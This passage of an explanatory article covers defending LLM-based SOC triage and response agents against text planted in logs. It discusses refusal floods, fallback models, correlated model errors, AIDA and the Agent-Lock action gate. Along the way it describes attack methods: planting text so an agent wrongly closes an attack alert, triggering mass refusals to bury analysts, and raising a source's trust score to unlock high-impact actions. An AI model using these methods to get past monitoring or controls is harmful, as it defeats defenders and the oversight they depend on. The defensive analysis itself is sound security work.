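The code around the model should check for a valid verdict. Checking for known signs of failure is less reliable because there are so many. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, for example, a run that reaches its turn limit can still show "end_turn", the stop reason for a run that ended normally. In the online shop example, a valid verdict would name the alert, use one of the permitted answers and arrive before a deadline. Anything else, including a refusal, a timeout or an empty answer, would get the status "assessment incomplete", as Olejnik recommends.

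Elastic's format puts the verdict on the first line of the answer. If a safety classifier cut the answer off after that line, a program that checked only that line would accept a verdict from an unfinished response. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal, so the code should check the stop reason before it reads the verdict.

Since refused material in the history causes further refusals, a retry should give the model only the fields that outsiders can't write, and leave the original record for an analyst. Frichette recommends quarantining sessions that keep refusing until someone has cleaned them. The alert itself has to stay in the queue during the quarantine, or the attacker will have succeeded in suppressing it.

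Each alert also needs its own model call and its own history, so that one poisoned record can't block the others. If a SOC puts 64 alerts in one prompt to save money, a single planted line can stop the analysis of all 64. Code could recover by repeatedly splitting the failed batch in half and retrying each half. If only one alert were poisoned, this would isolate it in six rounds, using 12 further calls. An attacker who poisoned many alerts would make this much slower.

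### Retrying on another model

Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on another of its models, and developers can name up to three. This should reduce the number of innocent refusals that reach analysts, but its limitations matter during an attack. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the retry, so a timeout or an overloaded server doesn't. If the backup model has reached its rate limit, the original refusal comes back, and Anthropic warns that "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". Refused requests also count towards the rate limits, so an attacker who causes enough refusals could use up the backup model's limit as well.

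The backup may also be a weaker model. Anthropic says that a flagged request may go to a less capable model, depending on the category. An attacker could try to exploit this by injecting one text that makes the strong model refuse and another that deceives the backup. No published test seems to cover this, but a SOC can guard against it by letting the backup escalate alerts but not close them.

Rewording requests can help with innocent refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, removing statements of authorisation from requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. A SOC could try removing such statements from its system prompt, though an agent needs code to do the rewording that a person would do by hand.

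If the retries fail, Frichette suggests running a deterministic rule or handing the alert to a person. Rules can only partly replace the model. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a test on six invented alerts in which a set of rules found 75% of the attacks and a language model found all of them. The difference is probably one attack, so the test is weak evidence of the size of the gap. A rule can safely move an alert up the queue, but it shouldn't close an alert that the model failed to assess just because the rule found nothing.

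### Counting alerts in and verdicts out

A separate program can compare the SIEM's list of alerts with the list of outcomes, and raise an alarm for any alert that has no outcome by its deadline. An outcome might be a closure by a script or an agent, a new case, or a hold. The program has to match individual alerts rather than compare totals, because the totals still agree if a retry writes two outcomes for one alert while another alert gets none.

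This check would have exposed the outage in Vobbili's pipeline, which treated the backup model's empty answers as nothing to report. It doesn't depend on why a verdict is missing, so it also catches crashes and new stop reasons that the pipeline's developers didn't foresee. It has to run outside the pipeline and send its alarm by another route. Someone also has to notice if the check itself stops running.

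Wilson advises watching silent closures first, which suggests also tracking the share of alerts the agent closes under each detection rule. A jump in that share for one rule might mean that planted text is making the agent wrongly close many alerts, but a single wrong closure wouldn't noticeably change it.

### What it costs to hold unfinished alerts

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day and its model refuses one in 10,000 for reasons unrelated to an attack. Failing closed then adds ten human reviews a day. At 15 minutes each, the low end of Elastic's estimate for a manual investigation, those reviews take two and a half hours in total.

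Now suppose an attacker triggers 5,000 more refusals from 50 network addresses.

| Invented example | Ordinary day | Flood, each alert reviewed | Flood, grouped by address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts without a verdict | 10 | 5,010 | 5,010 |
| Items for analysts | 10 | 5,010 | 60 |
| Analyst time at 15 minutes per item | 2.5 hours | About 1,250 hours | 15 hours |

Reviewing every held alert would occupy about 157 analysts for an eight-hour shift. No SOC can do that, so a real attack could easily sit in the queue until it is too late for a response to help. Failing closed without limits would therefore turn denial of analysis into flooding. The SOC could at least see the flood, and an alarm on refusals would alert it to the problem.

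The estimate of ten ordinary reviews may be too low. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 12.2% of all requests but none of those about log analysis. If 1,000 of the day's alerts required malware analysis, and the model refused these at the study's rate of 34.3%, analysts would have 343 extra reviews, or about 86 hours of work. The study used models from 2024, so a SOC should measure its own rate before deciding how many analysts it needs.

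That rate also determines where to set the alarm. If innocent refusals were independent and averaged ten a day, more than 20 would occur on only about one day in 600. An alarm set at that level would rarely be false, but an attacker who needed only one refusal would stay far below it. Real refusals cluster, for instance when the same malicious file reaches many laptops, so false alarms would occur more often than one day in 600.

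Rate limits can cap how many alerts from one source get a separate review. The rest must go into a group, because a limit that discards them fails open. Elastic's workflow already gathers recent related alerts, which would supply much of the information needed for grouping. An attacker can switch addresses, so the SOC may also have to group alerts by targeted machine, detection rule or repeated wording.

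Grouping requests can hide a successful attack. If one of the 5,000 requests is the SQL injection that worked, an analyst may open a few of the others, see only noise and close the group. Before anyone closes the group, code should pick out the requests that differ in fields the server recorded itself. The successful injection would stand out because its reply was unusually large.

If a second model from another company answered nine in ten of the requests that the main model refused, about 500 of the 5,010 would remain ungrouped. ESET calls for using several models and letting no single one declare code safe, but this works best when the models fail for different reasons.

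### When two models fail together

If two models each refused one harmless alert in 10,000, independently of each other, both would refuse the same alert about once in 1,000 days. But the same exploit code or forbidden request can make both refuse, and two models from one provider can fail in the same outage. A downloadable model on the SOC's own machines, like the one Hugging Face used, avoids the shared outage and may have different safeguards, but a padded file can still exceed its context window.

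Models can also give the same wrong verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five ways of organising a triage agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. The five ranged from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations with a majority vote. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, their individual miss rates would have led to at most about nine shared misses.

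All five used GPT-4.1, so agents built on different models would probably overlap less. Even so, at least one of the five escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, while the best single approach escalated 134. At least one also escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. A SOC that closes an alert only when two differently built agents agree would therefore miss fewer attacks but send more false alarms to its analysts.

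Asking the same agent to check itself does not have this benefit. When one approach reviewed its own verdicts within the same conversation, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Another corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. None of these alerts contained planted text, but if one had, the text would still have been in the model's context during the review.

### Making a benign verdict harder to reach

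The agents in that study closed alerts too readily when their searches found nothing. ReAct, which chooses each search based on the result of the previous one, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when it retrieved no records and 30.3% when it retrieved some. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

The researchers then built AIDA, which requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than the five approaches did. One agent requests searches, and ordinary code runs them and logs whether each returned records, returned none or failed. The agent proposes a verdict and cites the records that support it. Another agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge, also a language model, then decides or asks for another round. The judge may dismiss the alert only if evidence shows the activity was harmless, or if the investigation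 was complete enough to justify closing it.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five. Going by the paper's precision figure, it escalated only 12 harmless alerts. The extra agents don't seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone found the same number of attacks as the full system with less than a fifth of the tokens. The judge mainly removed false alarms. All 31 proposed verdicts that it overturned in the main test had wrongly called harmless activity an attack. The judge could also help against decoys, unless the attacker has supplied convincing evidence for them.

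AIDA hasn't been exposed to planted text. A SOC could make it harder for a cover story to pass as evidence by having code check each citation. Suppose the user agent in the shop example contains a claim that the request is part of an approved security test, along with a ticket number. Code would look up the ticket in the company's change records and compare the address, target and time. If no ticket matched, the alert would stay open whatever the model's verdict. In *When Your Logs Attack Your Security Agent*, a talk scheduled for August 2026, Rossouw recommends "output grounding gates", a similar kind of check on model output.

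An intruder using a stolen administrator account during real maintenance could still pass such a check. The check would also hold many harmless alerts at companies that keep poor records.

### Test attacks and rules that bypass the agent

A SOC can insert alerts about invented attacks and check that the agent flags them. One such alert every ten minutes would reveal a general outage quickly. The list of test alerts has to be kept where the agent can't access it. If the alerts themselves carried a marker, the agent might treat them differently, and an attacker might copy the marker.

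Some test alerts should contain planted text. Wilson altered only one piece of evidence per trial, which makes it possible to tell which alteration changed the verdict. A SOC could repeat such tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, but it would have to compare the results with the agent's normal error rate.

Test attacks do little to detect an intruder who uses a new injected text, because the text affects only the alerts that contain it and the agent would go on flagging the test alerts correctly. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts can reveal frequent errors, but it will rarely find a particular intrusion. If the agent closes 60,000 alerts a day and analysts recheck 100, any one wrong closure has a 1 in 600 chance of being in the sample.

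For the most serious attacks, a deterministic rule should alert a person whatever the agent concludes. The shop might have a rule that alerts an analyst directly when a request contains database code and the reply is far larger than normal. The SOC has to keep such rules few and precise, or its analysts will again face the backlog of alerts that led it to buy agents. The rules also detect only attacks that somebody has thought to describe.

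### Fewer permissions, and people who approve changes

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so the principle of least privilege gives each program only the permissions its task requires. The shop's triage agent needs to read web logs but doesn't need to change DNS settings, whereas the coding agent in the Ghostjacking demonstration could do both.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that even a search tool may do more than it appears to. The common command "find", for example, can run a program on every file it matches, so they suggest giving an agent a version that only searches.

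In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with the NSA and agencies from four other countries. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. TinyFish quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A SOC could apply this by letting an agent disconnect a laptop for an hour, after which code reconnects it unless an analyst objects. A person would have to approve anything harder to undo.

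Human approval is a weaker safeguard when reviewers pay less attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Elastic's analysts now clear most alerts with a single click. Reviewers are also easy to mislead if they see only the agent's explanation, so they need the original log record and a description of the affected machine from the company's own inventory.

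### Design patterns for triage

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six ways to structure an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action, even if the text fools the model. They support them with ten worked designs for different applications, not with attack tests. None of the ten is a SOC, but these four patterns could apply to triage:

| Pattern | How a SOC might use it | What planted text could still do |
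|---|---|---|
| Plan then execute | The agent chooses its searches from the rule's name, before it reads the log | Distort the conclusion, or the details passed to a planned tool |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call assesses each alert and returns a fixed value, which code collects | Get its own alert called benign |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the log, while a model with tools handles only labels for its findings | Make the reading model report false findings |
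| Code then execute | The agent writes a program for the investigation, and the program runs on the log | Change the data that the program passes on |

In the dual LLM pattern, for example, the reading model can extract an attacker's address and store it under a label, and the model with tools can then order code to block whatever address the label contains. The attacker can't make the model with tools call a different tool, but might trick the reading model into storing the payment server's address under the label, so code would have to check the address before blocking it.

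Of the ten designs, the one for screening job applications is closest to triage. It uses map-reduce, so a dishonest applicant can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's. The researchers accept this, since an applicant could achieve the same by sending an impressive CV. In a SOC, the equivalent is an intruder getting their own attack declared harmless. Map-reduce therefore protects the verdicts on other alerts, but not the verdict on the intruder's attack.

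Deciding the searches in advance also has a drawback, because the agent may then miss an attack even if no one has planted text. Investigators often choose the next search based on what the last one found, and the agent can't do that.

### Agent-Lock

Agent-Lock places ordinary code between a response agent and the tools that carry out its actions. Addington presented it in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. He assumes that planted text or the model's own errors will sometimes mislead the agent, and designed Agent-Lock to limit the damage.

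The agent must submit each action in a fixed format that names the target, the supporting evidence and a way to undo the action. Code compares this with the company's records of machines, accounts and approved changes, then allows the action, blocks it or calls a person. The code always blocks the disconnection of a "Tier-0" machine, which is one the rest of the network depends on, such as the server that checks everyone's passwords. It treats any machine missing from the inventory as Tier-0. No log entry can change this rule, because the code doesn't read the log when applying it. Addington's proof of this assumes that the inventory is correct.

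Other rules depend on where the evidence came from. A user-agent header, for example, has a low trust score, so it can't justify a high-impact action. Agent-Lock should also block any series of actions that would cut the SOC off from its telemetry, such as isolating a machine that forwards logs.

Addington tested it on 50 synthetic cases, each run five times. Twenty contained real threats, 15 contained unusual but harmless activity, 10 contained planted instructions, and 5 contained forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

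| Result | Agent alone | Fixed format only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action on harmless activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong action on planted or forged text | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The checks added an average of 54 milliseconds per action and blocked 6% of valid responses. When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded, which supports his view that a well-formed request isn't necessarily safe. But eight successes among those 15 cases would be 53%, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% in the table. He may have counted a case as a success if it worked in any of the five runs.

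The absence of failures is encouraging, but with only 15 distinct cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%. Addington also wrote both the rules and the cases, and tested only the checks on individual actions, not the protection of telemetry or the limits on series of actions.

An attacker might be able to raise a source's trust score in Agent-Lock by first supplying honest entries that lead to minor, correct actions. After each outcome, Agent-Lock replaces the source's score *τ* with (1 − *η*)*τ* + *η* if the outcome was good, and with (1 − *η*)*τ* if it was bad, where *η* sets the speed of learning. With invented values of 0.2 for the user agent's starting score, 0.1 for *η* and 0.8 for the level that permits high-impact actions, fourteen good outcomes in a row would lift the user agent above that level. A fixed ceiling below that level, applied to the score of every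 field that outsiders can write, would prevent this.

Agent-Lock's list of disruptive actions includes disconnecting machines, shutting them down, revoking accounts and changing access rules. It doesn't include closing an alert, so an agent that believed the false message in the shop's log could still dismiss the SQL injection alert. A SOC could apply the same checks to closing an alert, and require evidence from a source the attacker can't write to.
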